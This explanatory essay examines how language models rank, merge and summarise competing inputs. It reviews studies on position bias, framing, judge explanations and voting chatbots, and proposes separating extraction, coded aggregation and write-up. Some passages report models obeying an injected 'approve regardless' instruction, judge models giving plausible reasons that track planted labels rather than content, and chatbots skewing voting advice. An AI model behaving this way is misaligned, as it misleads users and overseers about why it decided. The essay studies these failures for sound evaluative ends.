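A model that summarises competing proposals and names the strongest has usually read them all at once, rather than scoring each one or comparing them in pairs. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) tested how much such rankings depend on the input order. They had three small open models each rank 25 films or books for a user, based on the user's history, 20 times with the candidates shuffled. They read the rankings from the models' internal probabilities, so the same input always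 gave the same ranking and only the shuffling could change it.

They used three measures.

- Pairwise instability is how much the preference between two items depends on where they stand. Suppose P outranks Q in 80% of shuffles when P is near the start of the input and Q near the end, but in only 30% when they are the other way round. If those are the two extremes, the instability is 0.5.
- Global inconsistency starts from the single ranking that best fits all 20 results. It is the share of the pairwise preferences that contradict that ranking.
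- Output consistency is the average Kendall's tau between the rankings from different shuffles.

They also tried three remedies. Bootstrapping uses a Borda count to combine three shuffled runs. SGS takes the top item, removes it, shuffles the rest and repeats until the list is complete. STELLA estimates how strongly the model favours each position and corrects for it. The ranges below cover the three models and both datasets.

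| Method | Pairwise instability | Global inconsistency | Output consistency (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no remedy | 0.39–0.54 | 0.10–0.14 | 0.58–0.70 |
| Bootstrapping | 0.24–0.33 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.72–0.80 |
| SGS | 0.19–0.27 | 0.06–0.08 | 0.76–0.83 |
| STELLA | 0.83–0.89 | 0.33–0.39 | 0.06–0.12 |

Without a remedy, shuffling the input reversed between 15% and 21% of pairs. The instability figures probably overstate the effect. If the input has three regions (start, middle and end), a pair of items can occupy nine combinations of regions, so 20 shuffles give only about two observations of each. With so few observations, the highest and lowest values can differ widely by chance. Tau doesn't have this weakness, and it puts the four methods in the same order as the instability figures do.

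In the setting for which Bito and colleagues plotted positions, STELLA evened out how often each input position reached the top five, as a correction for position bias should. It also put a relevant film or book in the top five more often than any other method. Surprisingly, though, its rankings from different shuffles were almost unrelated.

Suppose a program ignores the designs and picks a winner at random. Over many shuffles, every position wins equally often, so the program passes a test for even exposure. Its ranking is still worthless, because in a valid ranking the same design wins whatever its position. Even exposure shows only that a method doesn't consistently favour certain positions.

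STELLA found too many relevant items to have been choosing at random. But it learns only from the item that the model ranks first in each run, so it may have little information about the lower ranks.

SGS was the most consistent, but ranking 25 items took 25 runs one after another. None of the three models had more than about seven billion parameters, so we shouldn't assume that leading models are equally unstable.

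The bias can also favour either early or late items. Without a remedy, Llama-3.2-3B favoured films that came late in the input. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, found the opposite in models that other researchers had trained to rank search results. They took 20 passages that a search engine had retrieved for a question and moved the relevant one from first place down to last. These models did worse when the relevant passage came late.

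Qiao and colleagues suggest two causes. One is the architecture, since attention tends to weaken with distance and to favour the earliest tokens regardless of their meaning. The other is the training data. Search results are roughly sorted by relevance, so the relevant passage was usually near the top of the training examples, and the model learned to favour passages there.

A model can reasonably learn to favour items near the top of a list, because position in search results is evidence of relevance. When Qiao and colleagues trained a model to treat all positions alike, it did slightly worse than its rivals if the relevant passage was among the first three or four. But position is not evidence of relevance in a pile of building designs sorted by the architect's surname, and a model can't reliably tell the two cases apart unless the user explains where the order came from.

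### Does the wording of a probability change the advice?

People often ask a model for a yes or no on a single option, so there is no list to reorder, but the wording can still vary. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. One version of each decision gave the chance of success, such as 60%, and another gave the chance of not succeeding, 40%. The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

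The answer differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 21.6% for a Qwen model to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33.4%. Randomness explains only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, answers disagreed 7.1% of the time when the same wording was repeated and 34.3% of the time when the wording changed.

The models switched between yes and no in only 0.63% of cases. All the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". When the wording switched from gain to loss, 1,301 of the 2,153 changes were from uncertain to no and 681 were from yes to uncertain, so more than nine in ten made the advice more cautious.

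As with the half-empty glass, reacting to wording can be reasonable when a person chose the words, but it is harder to defend when a model chose them. Suppose a model summarises "60% of applicants succeed" as "40% of applicants fail", and someone then asks a second model whether to apply. The summary is accurate, but it makes the second model more likely to advise against applying.

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on the three models. Instructing a model to work out the chances of both success and failure and rely on them cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 22.8%. Restating the probabilities in one fixed form that gives both chances cut it to 6.7%, about the level of ordinary randomness. The restatement works mainly by removing the difference the model was sensitive to, since both prompts then give the same figures in the same form. That is good enough for practical purposes,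 and software can restate the probabilities before the question reaches the model.

The study measured only consistency. Most of the decisions had no correct answer, so we can't say whether the gain wording or the loss wording produced better advice.

### Emotional stories and explicit rules

The results were very different when models had a rule to apply. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested eight models on nine cases about loans, grade appeals and emergency triage, each with a rule that settled it. In one case, an applicant with a credit score of 672 wanted to refinance a mortgage, but the rule required 680, so the answer was no. Some prompts added a distressing story about housing insecurity and personal danger. Others added a passage of similar length about something irrelevant, such as a botanical garden.

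The stories changed the approval rate by an average of −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.4. More intense stories had no more effect than mild ones, and the result held when the prompt no longer told the models to ignore the story. When the researchers changed a decisive fact, such as raising the credit score to 700, the models gave the correct new decision 82.2% of the time, so they weren't just giving the same answer every time.

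Chun and Elkins contrast this with published studies in which emotional framing influenced people much more. No people judged these nine cases, so the comparison is rough. The cases were also easy in one respect, since checking 672 against 680 leaves little room for a story to influence the answer. In two of the grade appeals, which depended on whether a student's documents were good enough, the models responded correctly to changed facts only about half the time.

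The researchers deliberately left relevant facts out of the stories, whereas a real hardship letter might mention a lost job. The stories also contained no instructions. When the researchers added an instruction to approve regardless, seven of the eight models followed it.

The rule is a plausible explanation for the difference between this study and the one by Zhang and colleagues. We can't be sure, because one varied emotional stories and the other varied the wording of probabilities, mostly with different models. But a model that has to decide whether a 40% risk is acceptable must choose a threshold, and the wording can influence which one it chooses. It doesn't have to choose one when the lender already requires 680.

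### Why a good reason is weak evidence

Models usually give reasons for their choices, often good ones, so a reader might infer that the choices are based on those reasons.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested that assumption with five small open models acting as judges of summaries. In most of their experiments, the judge saw two paraphrases of the same summary, so the right verdict was a tie. The researchers attached labels that hinted at a verdict without stating it, for instance by saying that a language model had written one summary and older software the other.

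In one experiment, the judges first saw false labels, gave a verdict, and then saw the true labels. Those that answered directly changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries stayed the same. In other experiments, the judges' explanations changed substantially when the labels changed, even if the verdict did not. About 43% of these explanations from Mistral-7B used wording that matched the label.

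Asking for more reasoning did not help. Padding one summary with redundant text shifted verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points when judges answered directly, and by 9 to 14 points when they first worked through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. A model that has to comment on completeness can describe padding as detail.

A stricter procedure worked much better. The judge first wrote notes with quotations, without giving a verdict, and then scored the summaries from those notes alone. Padding changed at most 2% of verdicts, and revealing the true labels changed 5% to 22%. These judges also called most of the matching pairs a tie, which the direct judges almost never did. Part of the improvement may come from these ties, since a judge that finds no difference has no winner to switch.

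The study has no confidence intervals. Oddly, direct judges who saw false labels from the start barely moved towards the summary that the labels favoured. The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but perhaps not in a simple way.

A model's stated reason is evidence of what produced its choice only if we would be less likely to see that reason had something else produced the choice. If the model would have written an equally convincing paragraph for the other summary, the paragraph is about as likely either way, so it is almost no evidence of what produced the choice. The reason may still be true. A reader can check whether design Q is cheaper, for example, but to learn whether the model would have dropped Q had it been expensive, one has to change the price and ask again.

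Reasons can also mislead the next model that reads them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) gave 14 models wrong answers to assess, with or without an explanation. A plain, plausible explanation lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points on average, and an explanation written to persuade lowered it by 12.5 points. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead became more likely to reject wrong answers.

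### Ranking from summaries instead of full documents

When a model ranks options from summaries, omissions in the summaries can also affect the ranking. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025) studied this with search engines. GPT-4o summarised documents in about 80 or 120 tokens. Then GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged each document's relevance to a query from either the summary or the full text. The researchers used these judgments to rank 37 search systems in one collection and 59 in another, and compared the results with rankings based on human judgments.

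With GPT-4o as the judge, summaries did about as well as full documents. On the study's main measure of search quality, tau with the human-based ranking was between 0.91 and 0.94 for summaries, and 0.89 and 0.94 for full documents in the two collections. But in the larger collection, a measure that gives extra weight to the top places fell from 0.79 with full documents to 0.70 with summaries. Llama-3.1-8B was erratic on another measure of search quality, where its tau in the larger collection was 0.74 with full documents, 0.92 with the longer summaries and 0.60 with the shorter ones.

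This is good news for people who evaluate search engines, but it doesn't transfer easily to five building designs. The documents in these two collections were already short, so summarising them cut the judge's reading by less than 10%. Each system's place also depended on many separate judgments, so mistakes in opposite directions could cancel out, which can't happen when each design has only one summary. In the study by Lee and colleagues, where models judged single company filings, condensing the text changed the verdict in nearly a third of cases.

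### Merging several answers into one

Some systems collect several draft answers to the same question, from one model or several, and have another model merge them into a final answer. If the drafts disagree, the merging model has to choose between them, even though its task is nominally synthesis.

Suppose three drafts give March as a contract's expiry date and two give June. A plain vote picks March, and the three-to-two split is visible. A model merging the drafts might also write "March", or it might write "June" because one of the June drafts came first or was more persuasive. Either way, its answer probably won't mention the split.

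The case for voting is partly mathematical. If each draft is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time. Drafts from the same model tend to share mistakes, so the real gain is smaller, and it disappears if they all make the same mistakes. Some votes can also count for more than others. *Who can we trust?* has several models act as judges and combines their comparisons using estimates of how reliable each one is.

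Unlike a vote, a merging model can take the date from one draft and the notice period from another, or side with a single dissenting draft that quotes the relevant clause. It is unclear how often models do this well. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) examined a related method, debate, in which several models read one another's answers and revise their own. Across seven benchmarks, it found that a simple majority vote accounted for most of the improvement credited to debate. That is a reason to try a vote first when the answers are short enough to count. With long texts, someone has to extract each draft's claims before there is anything to count.

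### Voting advice from chatbots

People who ask a chatbot which party to vote for are also asking it to synthesise their own opinions and the parties' programmes. Dutch voters have long had online tools for this, such as StemWijzer, which shows how closely a user's answers to a set of statements match each party's answers.

In October 2025, shortly before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a test of four chatbots as voting aids. The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first in 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. The authority advised voters not to use chatbots this way.

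The mix of imaginary voters in the test could explain the 56% if most of them agreed with those two parties. But it can't explain the authority's other finding, that the chatbots hardly ever put some other parties first, including the Christian Democrats, even when a user's views matched one of them exactly.

A centre-right voter who gets the PVV as an answer has received a choice instead of a comparison, probably with a fluent explanation. StemWijzer's method is cruder, and its designers decide which statements to include, but a user who doubts the result can go through the statements one by one and see where each party agreed.

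## How can ranking and aggregation be moved out of the generated text?

StemWijzer can show how it reaches its results because voters and parties respond to the same fixed statements, so software only has to compare their answers. People who write to a council don't fill in a form, but a language model can fill one in for them, and an ordinary program can then count the answers. This design has three steps.

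1. **Extraction:** the model reads one source at a time and fills in an evidence record, a fixed set of fields that includes a pointer back to the source.
2. **Aggregation:** ordinary code applies a stated aggregation rule to all the records.
3. **Realisation:** the model puts the result into words, while code inserts the names, the numbers and the order.

The model never reads all the sources together. When it writes the final text, it has only the result that the code worked out.

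### The nine replies

Suppose the nine people who ranked sites for the new library had written letters instead. The model reads each letter separately and produces these records.

| Reply | Quoted words | Order | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A, please. B if not, and C only as a last resort." | A, B, C | – |
| 2 | "A, then B, then C." | A, B, C | – |
| 3 | "A. B is all right. C is too far out." | A, B, C | C is too far out |
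| 4 | "A first, C last." | A, B, C | – |
| 5 | "B. I could live with C, but not A." | B, C, A | – |
| 6 | "B, then C, then A." | B, C, A | – |
| 7 | "B, or C at a pinch. A floods." | B, C, A | A floods |
| 8 | "C, failing that B. No bus goes near A." | C, B, A | No bus goes near A |
| 9 | "C over B, and B over A." | C, B, A | – |

Code can check that the quoted words appear in the letter. This catches an invented quotation but not a misreading, so somebody should still compare a sample of records with the letters. Reply 4, for example, never mentions B, and the record puts B second because that is the only place left.

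The town published its rule for ranking the sites before anyone opened the letters. The code compares the sites in pairs and puts one above another if more people prefer it. If the majorities form a cycle, the code prints the pairwise results instead of an order. Here there is no cycle, and the order is B, C, A.

The model then writes sentences with placeholders, which are names that stand for values it doesn't type itself. One sentence might be: "Comparing the sites in pairs puts {first} first: {n1} people prefer it to {second} and {n2} prefer it to {third}." Code fills the gaps, and the finished paragraph reads:

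> Nine people ranked the three sites. When the sites are compared in pairs, site B comes first, because seven people prefer it to site C and five prefer it to site A. Site C comes second, because five people prefer it to site A. Site A has the most first choices, with four. One person wrote that site A floods, another that no bus goes near it, and a third that site C is too far out.

If the town had chosen to count first choices, A would have ranked first on the same records. Changing the rule takes a few lines of code and doesn't require rereading the letters. The rule gives no weight to the flooding, which might matter more than all nine preferences, but the town can read about it in the paragraph and look into it.

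### What placeholders can and can't prevent

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) describes SymGen, in which a model receives structured data and writes text that includes references to fields in the data. A program then replaces each reference with the field's value, so "visitor.city" might become "Portland". A reader can hover over the word to see which field it came from.

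SymGen also lets the model write passages without references and combine values, for example by adding two numbers. Both are useful in a match report, but in a consultation summary they would allow the model to do its own counting again. The town could forbid arithmetic in the template and have code reject any draft in which the model has typed a number or a site's name itself.

Even then, the model could put {second} where {first} belongs, and the paragraph would have the right numbers but the wrong winning site. It could also write that B is "comfortably" ahead, or that "only" five people prefer it to A. A fixed template written by a person avoids both problems. For nine letters and three sites, the town doesn't really need a model in the last step. Using one there is worth the risk mainly when the results vary too much for one template to fit them all.

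### Merging film reviews before writing

Aghaebe and colleagues tested a version of the whole design on 914 films, with an average of 94 short reviews each. They used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to record whether each review was positive or negative about the film's plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success.

A formula from a field of logic called belief merging then combined the records. It considers every possible description of the film, where a description *ω* marks each of the seven aspects as good (1) or bad (0). This gives 2⁷ = 128 descriptions. The distance between a description and critic *i* is

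*d*(*ω*, *i*) = |*ω*₁ − *c*ᵢ₁| + |*ω*₂ − *c*ᵢ₂| + … + |*ω*₇ − *c*ᵢ₇|

where *c*ᵢⱼ is the critic's score for aspect *j*, from 0 to 1. Aspects that the critic didn't mention drop out of the sum. The code adds up the distances to all the critics and picks the description with the smallest total. If several descriptions tie, it averages them.

In the film experiments, this method is much the same as majority voting, although Aghaebe and colleagues present it as an alternative. Each aspect adds separately to the total, so the code can decide each aspect separately. When critics give only yes-or-no scores, the formula is a majority vote on each aspect. If 60 critics praise the plot and 40 dislike it, "good plot" is 40 away from the critics and "bad plot" is 60 away, so the code chooses "good plot".

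The formula differs from a majority vote when some descriptions are impossible. The film experiments had no such restriction, but the three judges from earlier show how one would work. Suppose the law requires liability to follow from the findings on the contract and the breach. Each judge's own opinion then has a total distance of 4 from the three judges, while "no contract, no breach, not liable" has a distance of 5, so the three opinions tie for closest. Averaging them gives 2/3 for the contract, 2/3 for the breach and 1/3 for liability, which are the shares of judges who said yes. The formula prevents a contradictory ruling but doesn't produce a verdict.

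Merging also discards information that a fair summary needs. A script that 48 of 94 critics liked gets the same score of 1 as a script that 93 liked. The prompt that turns the merged result into sentences describes each aspect as either favourable or unfavourable. A model working from this can write that the script was weak and the visuals strong, but its input doesn't show that critics were split over the script. Passing on the counts as well would be easy.

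The comparison method, Fusion-of-N, gave a model all the reviews at once and asked for a summary. GPT-4.1 then scored the summaries out of 10 on how well they covered the opinions, represented their stance correctly, showed disagreement and conveyed which opinions were common. The table shows the average of these four scores.

| Model that wrote the summary | All reviews at once | Merged first |
|---|---|---|
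| GPT-5 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Merging fixed the poor results of the two Llama models but didn't help the Qwen models. GPT-5 did slightly worse with merging, mainly because its score for visible disagreement fell from 6.66 to 5.13. We might expect that drop if the merged input contains no disagreement between critics. Size alone doesn't explain which models needed merging, since Qwen3-4B did as well as GPT-5 without it.

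The Llama results are weaker evidence for the design than they look, because adding the merging step also changed which model read the reviews. With merging, a 72-billion-parameter model read them, and the small model only had to write up seven short statements. Without merging, the small model had to read about 94 reviews itself, and in the example that Aghaebe and colleagues print, both Llama models produced programming instructions instead of a summary. Some of the gain therefore comes from having a better model read the reviews. To separate the two effects, we would need to test a Llama model that also extracts the opinions, or one that receives the large model's records and does the aggregation itself.

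These results don't show that separate aggregation improves strong models' summaries. A stronger reason to use it is that it makes claims easier to check. If GPT-5 writes that critics liked a film's plot, a reader who doubts it has to go through 94 reviews, but with records the reader can sort a table.

### A coded rule can also be wrong

Moving the aggregation into code makes it repeatable, but code applies a bad rule as consistently as a good one. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) shows this happening with one of the most common rules, which is to accept a claim once enough sources support it.

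Wu's evidence record has four fields: the conclusion that the source supports, a reliability grade, a reason, and a pointer to the source. The grade depends on things the code can check, such as whether the source is long enough to be informative and whether the model gave a reason grounded in it. Wu doesn't base the grade on the model's stated confidence, because models estimate their own confidence poorly.

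Suppose the model finds support for a claim in 90% of sources when the claim is true and in 20% when it is false, and that a fifth of such claims are true, so the odds start at 1 to 4. Each source that supports the claim multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each source that doesn't divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8. Wu works out the first two rows below, and the same arithmetic gives the third.

| Sources read | In support | Not in support | Odds | Probability that the claim is true |
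|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | ¼ × 4.5² ÷ 8 = 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | ¼ × 4.5² ÷ 8⁴ = 0.0012 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | ¼ × 4.5⁴ ÷ 8² = 1.60 | 0.62 |

A rule that accepts any claim with two supporting sources treats the first two rows alike, although the claim is about 300 times more probable in the first. Wu calls this count-scale drift, because a fixed number of votes becomes a lower standard as the number of sources grows. Using the share of sources that support the claim helps, but it isn't exact either. The first and third rows both have two-thirds support, yet the claim is probably false in one and probably true in the other.

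The result applies if every source had the chance to support the claim and some didn't, because their silence is then evidence against it. If a source's silence isn't evidence, the drift disappears. For example, a letter about library parking that doesn't mention flooding is hardly evidence that the site stays dry.

A second problem is that hand-set weights can rank claims in the wrong order. Suppose four weak sources each support 55% of true claims and 35% of false ones, while one strong source supports 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Someone might give each weak source a weight of 0.3 and the strong one 1.0, as in one of Wu's examples. A claim supported by all four weak sources and not the strong one then scores 1.2, while a claim supported only by the strong source scores 1.0. But the evidence cuts the odds that the first claim is true to about a third of what they were, and raises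 the odds for the second more than fourfold. No pass mark can correct this, because any mark low enough to accept the second claim also accepts the first.

Wu proposes estimating from past cases how often each grade of source is right, converting each source's answer into evidence for or against the claim, and adding up that evidence. He states clearly how much of this he has tested.

| Claim | Basis |
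|---|---|
| A fixed vote threshold becomes easier to pass as sources are added | Derived, if silence is informative and sources err independently |
| Badly proportioned weights put claims in the wrong order | Derived |
| Adding up calibrated evidence fixes both problems | Derived; the working system still uses hand-set weights |
| Vote counting becomes less precise on cases with more sources | Predicted, not tested |
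| Reading sources separately gives more precise answers | Measured on 33 cases |

The measurements come from a system that reads documents to identify the reasons for an outcome. When the model read everything at once, 65% of the reasons it gave were right, and it found 61% of the right ones. When it read each document separately, with summaries of earlier ones for context, 82% of the reasons it gave were right, but it found only 46% of the right ones. A version that fell back on the most common reasons found some of the missed ones and matched the overall score of reading everything at once. Because there were only 33 cases, Wu treats these figures as a description of one system and draws no firm conclusion from them.

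The evaluation also left out every case in which the right answer was that no reason could be determined. The ability to return nothing is one of the design's main attractions, but the figures don't measure how well that ability works.

Wu's calculation applies only to questions with a true answer, such as whether site A floods. When the town asks which site people prefer, the replies are what it wants to measure, rather than evidence about a separate fact. A plain count suits that question, although the town still has to decide what to count.

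### Errors move from counting to deciding what counts

*When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model improves when code does its counting. The paper uses logs that AI agents produce as they edit software or act in a simulated home. A question about a log might be how often the agent opened a drawer. Qwen3-32B miscounted five of the eight types of action in one 150-step log, even though it was given the whole log.

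The TallyMem system turns the log into a table with one row per step. When a question arrives, a model writes a specification that names the steps to look at, the events to select, and the operation, such as counting or listing. A program runs the specification and returns the answer with the step numbers that support it. If a filter matches nothing, the program usually returns no answer, because an empty result is more likely to come from a bad specification than from a true zero.

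The researchers compared TallyMem with their own system for picking out relevant parts of the log. The figures are percentages of correct answers with Qwen3-32B.

| Test | Questions | Without TallyMem | With TallyMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories of 99 software projects | 776 | 35.2 | 49.0 |
| Generated questions with known answers | 645 | 82.8 | 93.8 |
| A general benchmark of agent logs | 2,496 | 69.8 | 71.1 |

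The first gain is 9.8 points instead of 13.8 if the baseline is a model that reads as much of the history as it can, which scored 39.2%. The gain on the general benchmark is small, presumably because most of its questions don't involve much counting.

Part of the second gain comes from how questions are worded. The simpler system already had a counter, but only certain words switched it on, and a coded step is reliable only if it is triggered reliably. The system was always right when a question about the simulated home asked "how many times" something happened, but it was right only 46.7% of the time when the same question asked "how often".

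Yang and colleagues then examined 148 wrong answers that the model gave despite having a computed result. In 42 of these, the benchmark or its judge was at fault, and two were unclear. Of the other 104, about half (51) came from a bad specification. The rest came from errors in the table, the model misusing a good result, or results that covered only part of the question, and none of the 104 came from the counting itself.

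Some bad specifications were simple slips, such as a search for "drawer 1" that also matched "drawer 10". Others came from a different reading of the question. When asked about actions on an object, the model would count every step that named the object, while the benchmark counted only opening and closing it. In 26 cases the researchers thought that the model's reading was defensible and the benchmark had just chosen another. These are decisions under the two-readers test, so more careful counting would not settle them. But they are now easy to find and object to, because the specification shows what was counted, which a paragraph containing a miscount does not.

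### Sorting the fields

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes engineers building a tool to summarise industrial shift logs for the next crew. They first gave a model the whole log and asked it for the whole summary in a fixed format. The format was always valid, but every summary had at least one required section missing or empty. An incoming crew might have found no list of pending tasks and assumed there were none.

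The engineers checked whether the value of each field in a spreadsheet was already in the log, and for over half of the fields it was. Code now copies times, severity levels and descriptions from the log, and the model answers narrow questions, such as what type of event an entry describes. Code then matches the answers to the original entries by ID number. If the model outputs a different value for a copied field, the software keeps the original and records the attempted change.

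This raised the share of complete summaries from 0% to 47%. Most of the remaining failures came from shifts with nothing to report, and the engineers fixed these by having the software record what it had checked for and not found. All the summaries were then complete. However, the test used only 15 invented logs, and a summary can be complete even if the model misclassified the events.

A public consultation could divide the work in the same way. Code would copy each person's postcode and the date of their reply, the model would label the reply with the options it supports and the concerns it raises, and code would count the labels by neighbourhood. Recording absences would be useful here too, because a statement such as "No reply mentioned wheelchair access" shows that the replies were checked for it, which readers can't infer from a summary that omits the subject.

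### Why not just tell the model to be fair?

Adding a sentence to the prompt is much less work, but Alessa and colleagues found that such instructions can backfire, as did Peters and Chin-Yee. An instruction not to rank may well stop a model from writing "overall, B is preferred", but it can't stop the model from putting B first or leaving out B's drawbacks, because every summary has to select and order its material.

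Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, told models to work out how many reviews were positive and how many were negative before summarising them, because psychologists have found that people reason better about "30 out of 100" than about a probability of 30%. They used 900 sets of eight product reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. In some sets the two sides were equal, and in others one side had three-quarters of the items.

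One of their measures compares the balance of opinion in the summary with that in the sources, and a lower score means a fairer summary. These are the scores for product reviews.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 35.1 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 28.0 | 26.9 |
| With "be fair with your output" | 34.8 | 30.7 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 27.6 |
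| Think step by step and count first | 30.7 | 25.9 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 28.0 |

Asking the models to be fair barely changed their scores, and three of the five did slightly worse. Asking them to count first helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini and made almost no difference to GPT-4o. It worsened the scores of both Llama models, although the larger one improved on the study's three other measures. In one example, the smaller Llama model ignored the instruction to count and wrote only the summary.

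The researchers also gave the models the true counts, which produced the fairest summaries of reviews. They treat this result as an upper limit because people who want a summary rarely know the counts in advance. An extraction step, followed by code to count the results, would supply the counts with some errors. It should also work better on long inputs than leaving the counting to the model.

Having the model count first is still an easy improvement for someone who has only a chat window, because the reader can at least check a figure such as "five of the eight reviews are positive".

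### Leaving out the paragraph

A more radical option is to print the extracted points instead of writing a summary. Kabongo, Satouf and Guigue (2026) propose this in *Rank, Don't Generate* for online shops that explain their product recommendations. One model extracts short statements from customers' reviews, a second removes those that break the rules, and software groups statements that mean the same thing. The shop then shows the top few, ranked by an explicit score.

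Each statement has to give one opinion about one feature, so "the product is fun and easy to use" becomes two statements. These are counted separately because a customer might agree with only one.

The researchers tested ways of predicting which statements a particular customer would make about a product. When they limited the choice to statements about that product, simple popularity counts did better on average than specially trained ranking models. This helps anyone who wants a rule they can explain, but predicting one customer's opinion is a different task from representing everyone's.

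A list of statements can't contain a stray "overall", and readers can see how each statement got its rank. But the ranking depends on how the statements are grouped. If the software counts "fun" and "enjoyable" as one point, that point may come first, but if it counts them separately, each may come below "easy to use". The library would likewise have to decide whether "no bus goes near A" and "A is hard to reach" are one complaint or two.

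### Objections to the split

Filling in a record already takes judgement. In the consultation on opening hours, a record with a single field for the first choice would drop the pay condition from reply 6 and leave a plain vote for B. Adding a field for conditions keeps the information, but whoever writes the rule then has to state whether a conditional vote counts. This still takes judgement, but the staff union can now find it in one field and one line of the rule, and object if it disagrees.

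Choosing the fields also selects content. The film study had seven aspects, none of them for music, so if a critic wrote mainly about the music, the main point did not fit any field. An "other points" field helps when there are nine letters and the town can print everything in it. With 3,000 letters, somebody has to group those points and decide which to print, which brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. The town could have a person read a sample of the letters first and add fields for whatever keeps coming up.

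Reading each source separately also loses the connections between them. "I agree with my neighbour at number 12" can't be understood without the neighbour's letter, and someone who writes "please ignore my last letter" is counted twice. A field for references to other letters would let code catch both cases. Wu instead gives the model summaries of earlier sources as it reads each new one. This restores some of the context, but a mistake in an early summary can affect every later reading.

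Sources may also share an origin. Wu suggests counting *m* related sources as *m*/(1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)) independent ones, where *ρ* measures how closely they agree for reasons other than the truth. Ten articles that copy the same press release would count as ten if *ρ* is 0, about 1.8 if *ρ* is 0.5, and one if *ρ* is 1. He offers this as a rough correction and hasn't tested it. It makes sense for claims of fact but is more debatable for preferences, because ten people who send in the same campaign letter are still ten people. The town might do better to report them separately.

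The split isn't always worth the work. Wu recommends it when the number of sources varies, some are much more reliable than others, readers need to trace each conclusion, and a wrong answer is worse than none. If a few similar sources agree, he would put them all in one prompt. A person could also handle a small job, such as nine letters, in ten minutes.

The hardest objection is that somebody still has to choose the rule. The town's three candidate rules gave three different orders, and putting one of them into code doesn't make it fairer than the others. It could make matters worse if staff ran all three, kept the one they liked and presented the result as the work of a neutral program. Publishing the rule with the invitation to write in would prevent that. If the town hasn't published a rule by the time the letters arrive, it can print the results under all three, and the council would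 then have to say publicly which one it is following and why.

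## How can one test whether a ranking has slipped back in?

Even if the library publishes its rule, has code count the replies and asks a model only to write up the result, the model can still call late opening "the clear favourite". Tests for this range from a quick word search to a careful reading by people. Most also work on a summary that a model wrote from a single prompt.

### Searching for words that rank

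A short script can search each draft for words that usually indicate a ranking, an aggregation or a choice. Each word it finds should be traceable to a value that the code computed.

| Type of word | Examples | What has to stand behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparatives | more, stronger, ahead of | Two computed values and the measure they share |
| Superlatives | best, main, most popular | A computed order |
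| Quantifiers | most, many, few, common | A count and a threshold |
| Verdicts | overall, on balance, mixed | The result of a stated rule |
| Advice | should, recommend, worth | A respondent's own words, with the respondent named |

The sentence "Three people put late opening first" passes the test because the code counted three people. "Overall, B is preferred" fails, so the writer has to delete it or state the rule used to rank B first.

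The search catches little beyond blunt wording. It misses "Late opening has the wind behind it", which contains none of the listed words, and no word list can detect that a drawback was left out. The search will also flag harmless phrases such as "the most recent reply", so a person should review the matches before deleting anything.

Automatic rejection can do as much harm as good. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested a commercial fact-checker on 29,320 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. One of the checker's rules, which compared the numbers in a claim with those in the document, wrongly rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones. The gap is largely because supported claims were much more common, as the rule rejected about 0.5% of each kind. A similar check was more useful on clinical summaries. *Mitigating hallucinations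 in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) reports that removing the checks on numbers and negation cut the system's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that were right, by more than 8%.

### Checking each sentence against a source

The next test is to check whether a named source or calculation supports each sentence. Software can do much of this with an entailment check. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) describe a typical version in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*.

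1. A language model splits the summary into short claims, keeping the original wording.
2. Code cuts the source into pieces of five sizes, from the whole document down to sixteenths of it, which makes 31 pieces at most.
3. A smaller model reads the claim beside each piece and estimates how likely the piece is to support it, contradict it or do neither.
4. The claim's score is the highest probability of support from any piece minus the highest probability of contradiction from any piece.
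5. If any claim scores zero or less, the system flags the whole summary. Otherwise it combines the scores with a geometric mean, which one weak claim pulls down sharply.

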